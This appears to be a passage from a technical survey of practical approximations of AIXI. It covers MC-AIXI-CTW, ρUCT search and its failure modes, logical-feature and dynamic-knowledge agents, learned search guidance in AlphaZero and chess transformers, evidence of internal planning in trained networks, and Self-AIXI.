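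Veness and colleagues also adapted the method to structured observations. The same recent bits can mean different things depending on whether the next bit describes a wall or a reward, so their factored version, FAC-CTW, uses a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward and multiplies the predictions. Each tree's context is one bit longer than the previous tree's, so it includes the bits the agent has just received. In their Pacman game, 24 trees of depth 96 or more require about 2,600 node updates per move. This number depends on the depth and the number of bits but not on how long the agent has run, so the agent doesn't slow down even over millions of cycles.

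If trees of the allowed depth with fixed leaf probabilities describe the environment, the total expected squared prediction error after $n$ steps grows only in proportion to $\log n$, so the error per step tends to zero. Veness and colleagues prove a similar bound for the agent's estimate of the value of any fixed policy. They also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum in environments where no mistake is permanent, though they concede that this argument is not fully rigorous.

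### Results in eight small domains

In the main experiments, each agent first learned a model while exploring and then played 5,000 cycles without exploring. Veness and colleagues list how much experience MC-AIXI-CTW needed to play optimally or nearly optimally, and the average reward it then earned per cycle. The table also shows how far back its context reached, which can be calculated from the context depth and the number of bits per cycle.

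| Domain | Task | Context reach (cycles) | Experience (cycles) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Find the goal among four cells that look identical | 11 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find the cheese in a maze where some cells look alike | 9 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, with 85% reliability, then open one of two doors | 9 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but listen sitting down and stand up before opening | 7 | 50,000 | 3.97 |
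| 4×4 grid | Find one corner of a grid where all cells look identical | 24 | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 3 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent's habit | 5 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an equilibrium strategy | 5 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

The best possible average in Kuhn poker is 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent's score equals the optimum to two decimal places. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) tested an earlier version without the factored trees and plotted its scores as fractions of the optimum. This version converged to optimal play in all six domains with a known optimum.

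The main comparison includes two rival agents. Active-LZ predicts with a tree based on Lempel–Ziv data compression. U-Tree grows a single tree of states and splits a leaf when a statistical test shows that the histories in it differ in value. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every domain. Active-LZ learned much more slowly than the others and could not play tic-tac-toe, because it has to list every possible observation on every cycle.

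U-Tree did well in most domains, but further learning may not correct a shortcut it has picked up, because it commits to one tree. An unlucky series of splits can leave it with a poor set of states from which its splitting rule never recovers. CTW keeps every tree in the mixture, so a tree that predicted badly at first can still gain weight later.

The comparison probably favoured MC-AIXI-CTW for two reasons. Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed, although they did tune it for each domain. They also set MC-AIXI-CTW's context depth and planning horizon separately for each domain, so they decided in advance how much of the past the agent could use.

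### An opponent's habit and a maze with ghosts

In biased rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that has just won a round with rock always plays rock again. In all other rounds it picks at random, so every choice has an expected reward of zero in that round. Scissors is still the best choice in those rounds, because losing to rock reveals the opponent's next move. A player who uses scissors in those rounds and paper against the repeated rock wins one sure point every four rounds on average, or 0.25 per round, which is also what MC-AIXI-CTW scored.

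The agent reached the optimum within a million rounds in Veness and colleagues' earlier tests. Active-LZ's designers reported that it was still below the optimum after 100 million rounds.

The agent's model contains only the opponent's habit, and the search derives the reply again each round, although the resulting play looks like the rule of thumb "scissors, and paper after losing to rock". The habit is the opponent's actual rule. It depends on one previous round, and the context covers five, so the learned regularity holds on every history this opponent can produce, and the agent can exploit it without a prediction shortcut.

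In the earlier tests on tic-tac-toe, the agent's main difficulty was learning not to lose immediately by playing on an occupied square. A short program could express this rule for all boards. But a suffix tree keeps separate counts for separate contexts, so the agent probably had to learn the rule piece by piece for many different boards, which would help explain the half-million cycles. It would then have learned something closer to a collection of local rules than to a general one.

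The largest test was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent observed only the walls around its cell, whether food or ghosts were in its line of sight, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was active. Veness and colleagues watched the trained agent and reported that it avoided walls, sought food and ran from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. Its performance improved with more experience and with more search.

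The failure to chase ghosts is weak evidence of a faulty model. Veness and colleagues list no reward for catching a ghost, so the agent may have had little to gain from it. The erratic behaviour in corridors is easier to explain by the short context. Each move takes 26 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four moves, and in a long corridor the last four observations can look the same almost everywhere. But the agent also planned only four moves ahead, and if there is no food within four moves, every path looks about equally bad. Running it with a longer context and the same planning horizon would help distinguish the two explanations.

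### Causes that lie outside the context

A depth limit can prevent a model from learning a perfectly regular pattern. In the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ..., each bit is the opposite of the bit two places earlier. A model with a two-bit context learns this quickly. A model with a one-bit context can't, because 0 and 1 follow a 0 equally often, and the same is true after a 1. Its predictions settle at 1/2. With more data, its weight shifts towards the single-leaf tree, which treats the bits as independent coin flips, because splitting on the previous bit doesn't improve the predictions.

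The total squared error grows by about 1/2 with every bit because the true rule is outside the class. For a model that includes the rule, it grows only logarithmically. Veness and colleagues point out that the error bound also implies that if the mixture keeps predicting badly, the class contains no good model. A designer could use this as a test of the class. But the agent's hypotheses can only attribute the errors to chance, so its planner assigns no value to looking for the cause.

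An agent can also come to rely on an imperfect recent signal when the true cause of a reward lies outside its context. Suppose a switch determines whether the red button gives a reward, and someone sets it 200 bits before the agent can press a button. A lamp agrees with the switch nine times out of ten. An agent with a 96-bit context learns that red gives a reward with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on. This is correct on average, and red is a better choice than blue, which gives a reward with probability 0.4. But the agent is wrong in the remaining tenth of cases, and more experience won't help it recognise them. With a context of more than 200 bits, the mixture could eventually learn to use the switch.

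Suppose instead that someone disconnects the lamp from the payments. If a leaf for "lamp on" has counted 900 payments in 1,000 presses, its estimated probability of payment stays above 0.4 until the agent has made about 1,250 more presses without a payment. The KT estimate gives old and new data equal weight, so a leaf with a long record of payments changes slowly. Deeper trees in the mixture can react sooner because a run of unpaid presses is a new context with few counts. Data can correct this error because the new rule is still within the model class.

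Veness and colleagues note that an extension of CTW removes the depth limit, though in the worst case each prediction takes longer as the history grows. The model class then includes every finite context, but distant causes can still be hard to learn. Suppose a reward bit copies an observation bit ten places back and the nine bits in between are random. A suffix tree can reach the tenth bit only by branching on the other nine, so it needs 1,024 leaves. The prior penalty for this tree is about 2,000 bits, and each leaf has to collect its own counts. By the CTW formulas, this tree outweighs the single-leaf tree after about 4,000 rewards. If the observation bit is twenty places back, it takes about four million. The benchmark domains are easier because most combinations of bits never occur in them.

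AIXI's prior gives the rule "copy the tenth bit back" a high weight because it is a short program. CTW's prior instead penalises the size of the tree, which only roughly measures how simple a rule is. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent needs prohibitive amounts of experience when accurate prediction requires a large tree, and that it is unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

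*Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) gives designers more control over this penalty by setting the prior through weights on the nodes of a tree. Designers can directly favour shallow trees, sparse trees or particular contexts. CTW's prior is a special case, and the calculation remains exact and recursive. A designer who suspected a distant cause could give that cause more weight from the start.

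The 2026 agent AIQI-CTW also has a limited context. For their comparison, Kim and Lee gave it the same context depths as MC-AIXI-CTW but had its trees predict returns instead of observations and rewards.

### Contexts made from logical features

Veness and colleagues suggested that each branching point could test any yes-or-no feature of the history, so a context need not consist of the most recent bits. The feature "the bit ten places back was 1" then needs one branching point instead of a tree with a thousand leaves. The CTW calculation works as before, but someone has to supply the features.

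*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) presents such an agent, called Φ-AIXI-CTW. Its features are statements in a formal logic that can refer to any part of the history. Using a large set of them would make learning too slow, so the agent first collects data and selects the features that best indicate when a particular reward is likely. The selection method emphasizes rare rewards, which ordinary methods tend to ignore. The truth values of the selected statements form the agent's state, and a version of CTW learns how states and rewards follow one another.

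In the main test, the agent had to control a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people, with 5,451 links between them taken from an email network. At each step it saw a positive test result, a negative one or none for each person. It could do nothing, quarantine a group or vaccinate a fifth of the population. These measures and every positive test lowered its reward, and ending the epidemic earned it a bonus. Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 candidate features, from which the selection mostly kept those describing the current infection rate and its rate of change in various groups, along with some apparently arbitrary features of recent actions.

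The agent learned sensible strategies. When vaccines were weak, it quarantined almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly, and when they were strong, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine at well-chosen moments. U-Tree and a second method that also splits states did not improve in this task, although they had the same features. Φ-AIXI-CTW's success depended heavily on the choice of features. When the researchers selected them with a standard random forest method instead, its performance declined during training.

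With strong vaccines, the agent also learned to keep vaccinating people who had already had both doses, although a person's immunity can rise only twice in an episode. Under the experiment's settings, each useless round lost the agent about 113 points, so twenty of them cancelled the bonus for ending the epidemic. Yang-Zhao and colleagues attribute the repeated vaccination to the features, which mostly describe the current infection rate. Even the full candidate set did not contain enough information to isolate the effect of earlier doses. If vaccination usually leads to higher rewards in a state that the agent visits often, the agent learns to vaccinate whenever it returns to that state, however often it has done so before.

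This is a prediction shortcut in a working approximation of AIXI. The rule that vaccination reduces future costs at this infection rate holds early in an episode but fails later, and the agent's model represents both situations the same way. More episodes would only refine the average over the two. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect that features based on better domain knowledge would solve the problem. They also caution that the relationship is hard to learn from data alone, so a suitable feature might not be enough.

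### Adding models while the agent runs

Φ-AIXI-CTW selects its features once, at the start, and cannot later add a useful one that it missed. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) addresses this problem by letting a human operator add new models during the agent's life. Its agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, keeps a weighted mixture of models whose members can change.

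A new model has no past predictions from which to set its weight, so DynamicHedgeAIXI assigns it the same past losses as the whole mixture. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual reward. The new model then gains or loses weight according to its own predictions. Suppose it enters with a hundredth of the existing models' total weight, and it assigns each reward a probability of 0.9 while they assign 0.5. At a learning rate of 1, its weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of 1.8 per reward, so it outweighs them after eight rewards.

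The weights depend only on how well each model predicts rewards, so describing irrelevant details accurately doesn't raise a model's weight. When memory is full, adding a new model means permanently removing an old one. In experiments that included epidemic control, Yang-Zhao and colleagues found that the agent adapted quickly to new knowledge that improved its performance. Their guarantee compares the agent with the best models available to it over time, so the agent can still repeat the vaccination mistake if no one supplies a model that keeps track of doses.

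The method also simplifies planning, which can prevent the agent from testing a new model. The agent estimates each action's value under each model as if it will follow that model's policy afterwards, then averages the estimates using its current weights. Suppose the agent in the two-button box has two presses left, puts weight 1/3 on the live model and 2/3 on the dead model, and has the best policy for each. Under the live model, pressing red first is worth 1.8 and pressing blue first is worth 1.3. Under the dead model, the values are 0.4 and 0.8. The averages are 0.87 for red and 0.97 for blue, so the agent presses blue, although the full planner would choose red. A longer horizon does not change this choice, because the agent already calculates the values under both models as if it will know which box it has after the first press. Without forced exploration, the agent never presses red,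 even if the button is live and the operator has supplied the correct model.

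## Shorter search and learned guides to it

To choose actions, MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with ρUCT, a search that samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures from the agent's context-tree model. Such a search needs rules for choosing which futures to sample and for judging those it does not follow in detail. A designer can write these rules, or the agent can learn them.

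### How ρUCT works

Veness and colleagues derived ρUCT from UCT, a search algorithm that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. UCT plans over the states of a process, while ρUCT uses the agent's whole history in place of the state, so it works with any model that predicts the next observation and reward. It runs four-stage simulations to build a tree of possible futures, in which decision nodes, where the agent acts, alternate with chance nodes, where the environment responds.

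1. Selection: starting from the present, follow a path down the existing tree. At a decision node, take the action with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus. At a chance node, draw an observation and reward from the agent's model.
2. Expansion: when the path leaves the existing tree, add one new node there.
3. Rollout: continue from the new node to the horizon, choosing actions by a cheap rule called the rollout policy and drawing observations and rewards from the model.
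4. Update: go back up the path, average the reward collected into each node's estimate and increase its visit count by one.

The score of action $a$ after history $h$ in the first stage is

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward from simulations that took $a$, $m$ is the remaining horizon, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the first term scales the value to a standard range. $T$ counts visits. Suppose that after 100 simulations in the two-button box, red has a scaled value of 0.33 from 10 visits and blue has 0.38 from 90. With $C=\sqrt2$, the bonuses are 0.96 for red and 0.32 for blue, so the next simulation tries red. Red's bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate, and most simulations then go to whichever button has the higher estimated value. Raising $C$ turns a deep, selective search tree into a short,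 bushy one.

The agent also updates its beliefs within each simulation. If it simulates a payment from red, it treats the box as live for the rest of that simulation. ρUCT then restores the original beliefs before the next one. The search can therefore value an action for the information the agent would gain from it.

ρUCT can stop at any time and return the action with the highest average. It can also keep the branch that matches what actually happened and continue from there at the next step, whereas AIXI starts again from nothing. The kept branch is a small search shortcut, since it stores values from earlier planning, but new simulations keep revising it.

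### Random rollouts as a built-in heuristic

Veness and colleagues got nearly all their results with a rollout policy that picks every action at random. The designers built in this heuristic, which estimates how good a position is from the reward an agent would earn by acting randomly from there.

The two-button box shows how this can mislead. With two presses left and a weight of 1/3 on the red button being live, pressing red first is worth 0.85 under full planning and pressing blue first is worth 0.8. Suppose the planner instead estimates these values by choosing the second press at random. The second press is then worth 0.35 on average, whichever button came first, so red first is worth $0.3+0.35=0.65$ and blue first $0.4+0.35=0.75$. The planner presses blue because a random second press makes no use of what the first one revealed, which leaves that information with no value in the estimate.

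Veness and colleagues tested a planner of this kind. It samples the first action of each simulation at random, continues with random rollouts and never builds a tree. With the same model, horizon and number of simulations, it matched ρUCT or came within 0.03 of its average reward in six of eight domains. They attributed this to their modest test domains, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

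The simpler planner scored lower than ρUCT in the other two domains: 0.20 against 0.25 in biased rock-paper-scissors, and −0.97 against 3.97 in Extended Tiger. In rock-paper-scissors, a random continuation doesn't exploit the opponent's habit, so the planner's value estimates don't favor scissors. In Extended Tiger, the agent must stand up before it can open a door. The door with the gold gives a reward of 30 and the door with the tiger gives −100, so opening a door at random averages −35. The planner therefore assigns a low value to standing up, even when the agent's model predicts where the tiger is. Listening gives −1 per cycle, so a score of −0.97 suggests that the agent did little else. This apparent caution would come from the rollout rule, not from anything the agent had learned about the tiger.

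### What a limited number of simulations leaves out

With a suitable $C$, ρUCT's estimates converge to the full expectimax values as the number of simulations grows, and the probability that it picks a suboptimal action tends to zero. In the limit the tree covers every future up to the horizon, so enough simulations correct for a bad rollout heuristic. They don't correct errors in the model or extend the horizon.

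*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed that UCT can choose poorly for an extremely long time before its good long-run behaviour begins. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the proofs. Its example is a chain of $D$ steps, and at each step the agent can leave or continue. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of $1-1/D$, each later exit gives $1/D$ less than the one before, and continuing to the end gives 1. Continuing looks worse in early samples, so UCT rarely goes far enough to find the best reward. For a chain of 16 steps, the paper's inequalities imply that UCT needs more than $10^{13}$ simulations to reach the end for the first time, while an exhaustive search of the same tree would examine 65,536 paths.

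This is a worst case, because the chain misleads the search at every step. In many real problems, the search gets better hints. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such results do not explain why UCT succeeds in games like Go with the few simulations available during play. Orseau and Munos's result still shows that a sampled search can do far worse than exhaustive search on a problem small enough for both.

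The benchmark domains needed far fewer simulations. MC-AIXI-CTW played optimally or nearly so in the 1D maze and Kuhn poker with 250 simulations per decision, which took about a tenth of a second. Both versions of Tiger needed 25,000 simulations and more than ten seconds per decision.

The horizon is a separate limit, because ρUCT chooses an exploratory action only if the benefit arrives within it. In these experiments the horizon ranged from 2 to 12 cycles, so Veness and colleagues added a separate rule for exploring, which AIXI does not need. During learning, the agent acted at random with a probability that started between 0.9 and 0.9999 and slowly declined.

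### An agent that learned its own rollouts

Veness and colleagues also ran the most direct experiment on whether an approximation of AIXI learns heuristics. In it, the agent learned its rollout policy. As the agent ran, a method based on context tree weighting learned to predict the actions that ρUCT chose. The agent then drew its rollout actions from these predictions instead of choosing them at random, so its past decisions guided its later searches.

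The researchers compared learned and random rollouts in the Cheese Maze, one of the benchmark domains, running each kind of agent with 100 and with 500 simulations per decision. They plotted average reward against experience. They report that learned rollouts, even in this simple form, can significantly improve ρUCT's performance, and that results were similar in the other domains they tried. They call the experiments preliminary and present the results in a single graph. They don't include a table of scores or state how many runs the graph represents.

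The learned policy is a search shortcut in a working approximation of AIXI, but ρUCT still compares the available actions and makes the final choice. The main benchmark scores come from agents with random rollouts, so this kind of learning did not contribute to them.

A learned rollout policy could help or hurt in the two-button box. Suppose the agent has learned to press red again after a payment and blue after a failure. Its rollouts then correctly value pressing red first at 0.85. But if the agent has pressed only blue in the past, it may learn to press blue whatever happens. Its rollouts then value pressing red first at $0.3+0.4=0.7$ and blue first at 0.8. The agent would therefore choose blue, which would add more examples of pressing blue and reinforce the habit for as long as the search was too short to correct it. More simulations would extend the search tree to the second press and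 restore the correct value.

The Cheese Maze trial does not test for this kind of self-reinforcement. An experiment could test for it by moving the cheese after the agent had learned its rollouts, then measuring how long the old habits slowed it down at different simulation budgets.

### Search budgets in a maze

If an agent has the true model of its environment, any shortfall from the best possible reward comes from planning or chance. Aslanides gave an agent the true model of the 10-by-10 maze, including the exact location of the reward dispenser, but on average it still earned less than the best possible policy. The planner, ρUCT, treats the model as a black box and doesn't track location, so it spends many simulations on plans such as "left, right, left, right" that return the agent to where it started. Planning took well over 99% of the agents' computing time.

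Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared several relatives of AIXI in such mazes, including the ordinary Bayesian agent, a Thompson sampling agent, an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet ruled out (the MDL agent), and three agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. By default, each agent used 600 simulations per decision, looked six steps ahead, and ran 50 times.

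The comparison between the Bayesian and Thompson sampling agents depended on how Aslanides and colleagues measured the search budget. When each agent ran 600 simulations, Thompson sampling did worse. But Thompson sampling plans with one sampled hypothesis, while the Bayesian agent has to update a mixture of up to a hundred hypotheses, so each Thompson sampling simulation takes much less computation. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, the gap narrowed. The longer horizon probably helped Thompson sampling too.

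In one case, better information made the Bayesian agent plan worse. It collected less reward from a dispenser that gave reward every time than from one that did so with probability 0.75, although the reliable dispenser is easier to identify. Aslanides and colleagues explain that a reliable dispenser lets the agent rule out squares quickly, which leaves few candidates and makes planning difficult with a short horizon. Once the agent has ruled out every square within six steps, all the paths it can simulate look equally bad, so it has no reason to head for the squares that remain.

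The MDL agent did significantly better than the Bayesian agent when the dispenser was reliable. With an unreliable dispenser, it had got stuck at a possible location, but now a single visit ruled out a square. The MDL agent's list of hypotheses started with squares near its corner, so it checked those first, while the Bayesian agent often went deep into the maze without finishing the nearby squares. This ordering was a good search heuristic in a maze where the dispenser was not too far down the list.

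Aslanides and colleagues also changed the model class. With the first model, the agent knows the maze's layout and is uncertain only about where the single dispenser is. With the second, it learns about each tile separately and allows for several dispensers. The Bayesian agent explored more with the second model, and sometimes left a dispenser it had found to look for another. The 2017 paper reports that the agent earned significantly more reward with the second model, but Aslanides's thesis reports that it earned considerably less, so the increase in exploration is the more reliable finding.

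The effect was clearer in the knowledge-seeking agents. One of them values observations by how much they reduce its uncertainty. In the thesis, it visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable squares within 200 steps when it used the tile-by-tile model, and 77.2% when it used the first model. Under the first model, the agent is uncertain only about where the dispenser is, so once it finds the dispenser, every action has the same value and it wanders at random.

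Another of these agents values improbable observations, with no upper limit on their value. ρUCT needs such a limit to scale its values, so the programmer had to guess one. The thesis argues that too low a guess makes the agent pursue ever less likely events, while too high a guess makes the exploration bonus far outweigh the values. A number that the designer chose for the planner can thus change the goal the agent appears to pursue.

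In a demonstration from *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018), an agent with the tile-by-tile model settles at the worse of two dispensers because its horizon is too short to capture the value of exploring further. At each step, it calculates again that nothing within its horizon is worth leaving the dispenser for. This makes it look as if it has learned a rule such as "stay with the first dispenser that gives reward", although it stores no such rule.

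### Policies and values that guide search

AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go, relies on a neural network with two outputs to guide its search. The policy output gives each move a probability of being worth examining, and the value output estimates how the game will end from a given position. The value estimate replaces the rollout, so the search can judge a position without simulating a path to the horizon.

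The policy output changes the exploration bonus. In Orseau and Munos's notation, slightly simplified, the search selects the move $i$ with the highest

$$Q_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n_i+1},$$

where $Q_i$ is the move's average value so far, $P_i$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of visits to the current position and $n_i$ is the number of visits to the move. The constant $c$ is typically 2 or 4.

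During training the program plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy output to predict the share of search visits each option received at each move, and the value output to predict the result of the game. The improved network then guides the next searches, which usually find better moves and provide better training examples. The Cheese Maze trial also learned to predict the search's visit proportions, but it used context trees instead of a neural network and had no learned value.

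A learned policy saves computation by directing the search away from moves that look bad, but this can make the search miss a good one. Suppose there are two moves, $c$ is 4, and the search counts an untried move as worth 0. The network favours a move with a value of 0.5. If it gives the other move a probability of 1%, the formula first tries that move after about 325 simulations. At a probability of 0.1%, it takes about 17,600 simulations. A program with a budget of 400 simulations would therefore try the other move at 1% but never at 0.1%, where the search could not correct the network even if that move was better.

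Orseau and Munos extended their worst-case proof to this kind of search, assuming that the policy gives both actions equal weight and that values are averages of observed rewards. In a chain of 20 steps with $c=4$, their bound implies more than $10^{77}$ simulations, although the full tree has only about a million paths. A trained network is useful because it weights the actions unequally. If it has learned to favour continuing, the search can reach the end quickly, but a network trained mostly on the early exits would make the delay worse.

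AlphaZero is given the rules of its games and does not weigh hypotheses about what world it is in, so it approximates only AIXI's planning. Its planning shows that an agent can learn a search shortcut and still use search to check it.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They used amortised inference, which means training a network to give immediately the answer that a long calculation would give. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, did the long calculation. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. This would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days.

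They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict these estimates from the position and a candidate move. To play, the program uses the network to score every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without simulating any replies.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among their networks and other engines, with and without search. They tested each program on 10,000 puzzles, in which it had to find the whole solution.

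| Player | Search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
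| Stockfish 16, the network's teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Its value network alone played better than the new transformer, and adding search raised its rating by 440 points. By the usual rating formula, that lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93%. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network. Both networks were strong players without search, but search still improved their play.

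The transformer remained 412 points below its teacher. Increasing its size from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take a better architecture or training method instead of more scale. They caution against reading much into comparisons between the engines, which differ in their training and the information they receive.

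The network must have learned something that carries over to new boards, because memorised positions can't explain the result. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, and almost every new game soon reaches a position that no one has played before.

The network also cannot account for draws by repetition, because its input contains little more than the current position. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network gives a winning move the same score whether or not it would cause the third occurrence. More training on this input cannot fix the problem, just as the epidemic agent could not learn to count doses that its features left out. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround outside the network.

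*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, published later in 2024, aimed for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues had studied how well a network could copy a search. The paper shows several positions in which its CF-240M network seems to take account of distant consequences. In one, the network finds the only drawing move and correctly judges that the opponent cannot break through. In another, it advances a pawn to trap a rook, but does not do so when a white pawn that the trap depends on is missing. In a third, it finds a long king march that Nigel Short once played. These are selected examples, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does so. The rook position is the most informative, because removing one pawn tests whether the network responds to the reason the move works or only to the general look of the position.

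### Search inside trained networks

A network that plays well without an external search may have stored many good responses. It may also have learned to work out some consequences of its moves internally. Researchers can rarely distinguish these possibilities from play alone, so they have examined the networks' internal activity.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero on puzzles in which the best first move depends on a later one. Altering the network's internal activity at the square where the player's second move would land harmed its choice of first move far more than altering most other squares did. A simple classifier trained on the network's activity also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. The network therefore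 represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. The evidence covers short tactical sequences and does not show that the network compares many alternatives as a tree search does.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers trained it only on reward and gave it neither a world model nor a search procedure. Its network is recurrent, so it can process the same position repeatedly while carrying information from one pass to the next.

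Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity for each square, the direction from which the agent would later step onto it and the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a map of the intended route. By following the map over successive passes, the researchers saw the agent extend and revise its routes before carrying them out. The process resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different route, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. This test was needed because a classifier can find information that a network holds but never uses.

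The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. It began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the internal plans appeared. A stored response would not improve with extra time, so this benefit supports the view that the agent was working out its moves.

Each network in these studies supplies an action or a value in place of an explicit search, but it may carry out a limited search internally, shaped by the problems it was trained on. Replacing the planner in an approximation of AIXI with a trained policy therefore does not necessarily remove planning from the agent.

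A single-pass network such as the chess transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute consequences, however difficult the position. The Sokoban agent can use more passes and, like ρUCT, can correct some mistakes given more time, but no theorem guarantees that its internal search will converge to the best action.

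## Predicting one's own actions instead of planning

AlphaZero learns which moves are worth examining, then uses search to check what it has learned. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues defined in 2023, does almost no such checking. It learns to predict its own behaviour and chooses each action assuming that it will behave as predicted from then on. Learned habits are therefore part of the agent's definition. Experience can correct a bad habit only if the agent reaches situations in which its prediction about itself is wrong.

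### A model of the world and a model of oneself

Self-AIXI uses the same kind of mixture environment $\xi$ as AIXI. It adds a mixture policy $\zeta$, which is a weighted average of the policies $\pi$ in some class $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

The weight $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ reflects how well the policy $\pi$ has predicted the agent's own actions so far. Bayes' rule updates these weights after every action, just as it updates the weights on environments after every observation. To value an action, the agent averages over both mixtures, and it then takes the action with the highest value:

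$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^\pi_\nu(h,a),\qquad \pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a).$$

AIXI uses $Q^*_\xi$ where Self-AIXI uses $Q^\zeta_\xi$. AIXI assumes it will make the best possible choice at every later step, and it must search exhaustively to find those choices. Self-AIXI assumes it will make the choices its self-model predicts, good or bad, so it maximises only over the present action.

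An agent that predicts its own actions can estimate values more easily, because it averages over predicted behaviour instead of searching for the best plan with samples that can miss a good branch. If it simulates a thousand futures for each action with the two models, it can estimate a return between 0 and 1 with a standard error of at most 0.016, however many branches the full tree has.

Self-AIXI improves in small steps. It takes an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the average action its self-model predicted. That action enters the history, so the self-model becomes more likely to predict it in similar situations. The agent then expects to handle those situations well, so it assigns a higher value to earlier actions that lead to them. Catt and colleagues compare this to TD(0), a standard learning method that corrects each value estimate using the estimate one step later.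 With enough repetition, the agent's predictions about its later choices can give it the foresight that AIXI gets from search.

### A pessimistic prediction that confirms itself

An agent plays the same short game over and over. In each episode, it can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.6, or a risky one, which leads to a fork. At the fork, the good path gives a reward of 1 and the bad path gives 0. Both actions take the same amount of time, and the agent already knows all the rewards. It doesn't know which path it will take if it reaches the fork.

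AIXI would take the risky action in the first episode, because it assumes that it will choose well later and so values the action at 1. Self-AIXI consults its self-model. Suppose the self-model keeps separate counts for each situation and uses the KT estimate from context trees. After $n$ visits to the fork, of which $g$ ended on the good path, it predicts the good path with probability

$$\frac{g+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

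Before any visit this is 1/2. The risky action is therefore worth $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0=0.5$, and the agent takes the safe one.

After a thousand episodes in which the agent has always taken the safe action, the self-model gives that action a probability of 0.9995. It still gives the good path at the fork a probability of only 1/2, because the agent has never been there. The agent loses 0.4 per episode for as long as this continues. Yet if someone put it at the fork, it would compare 1 with 0 and take the good path immediately.

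If the agent takes the risky action once, for any reason, and then chooses the good path, the prediction rises to $1.5/2=0.75$. This makes the risky action worth more than 0.6, so the agent takes it again in the next episode instead of returning to its habit. Further successes raise the prediction to 0.83 and then 0.875.

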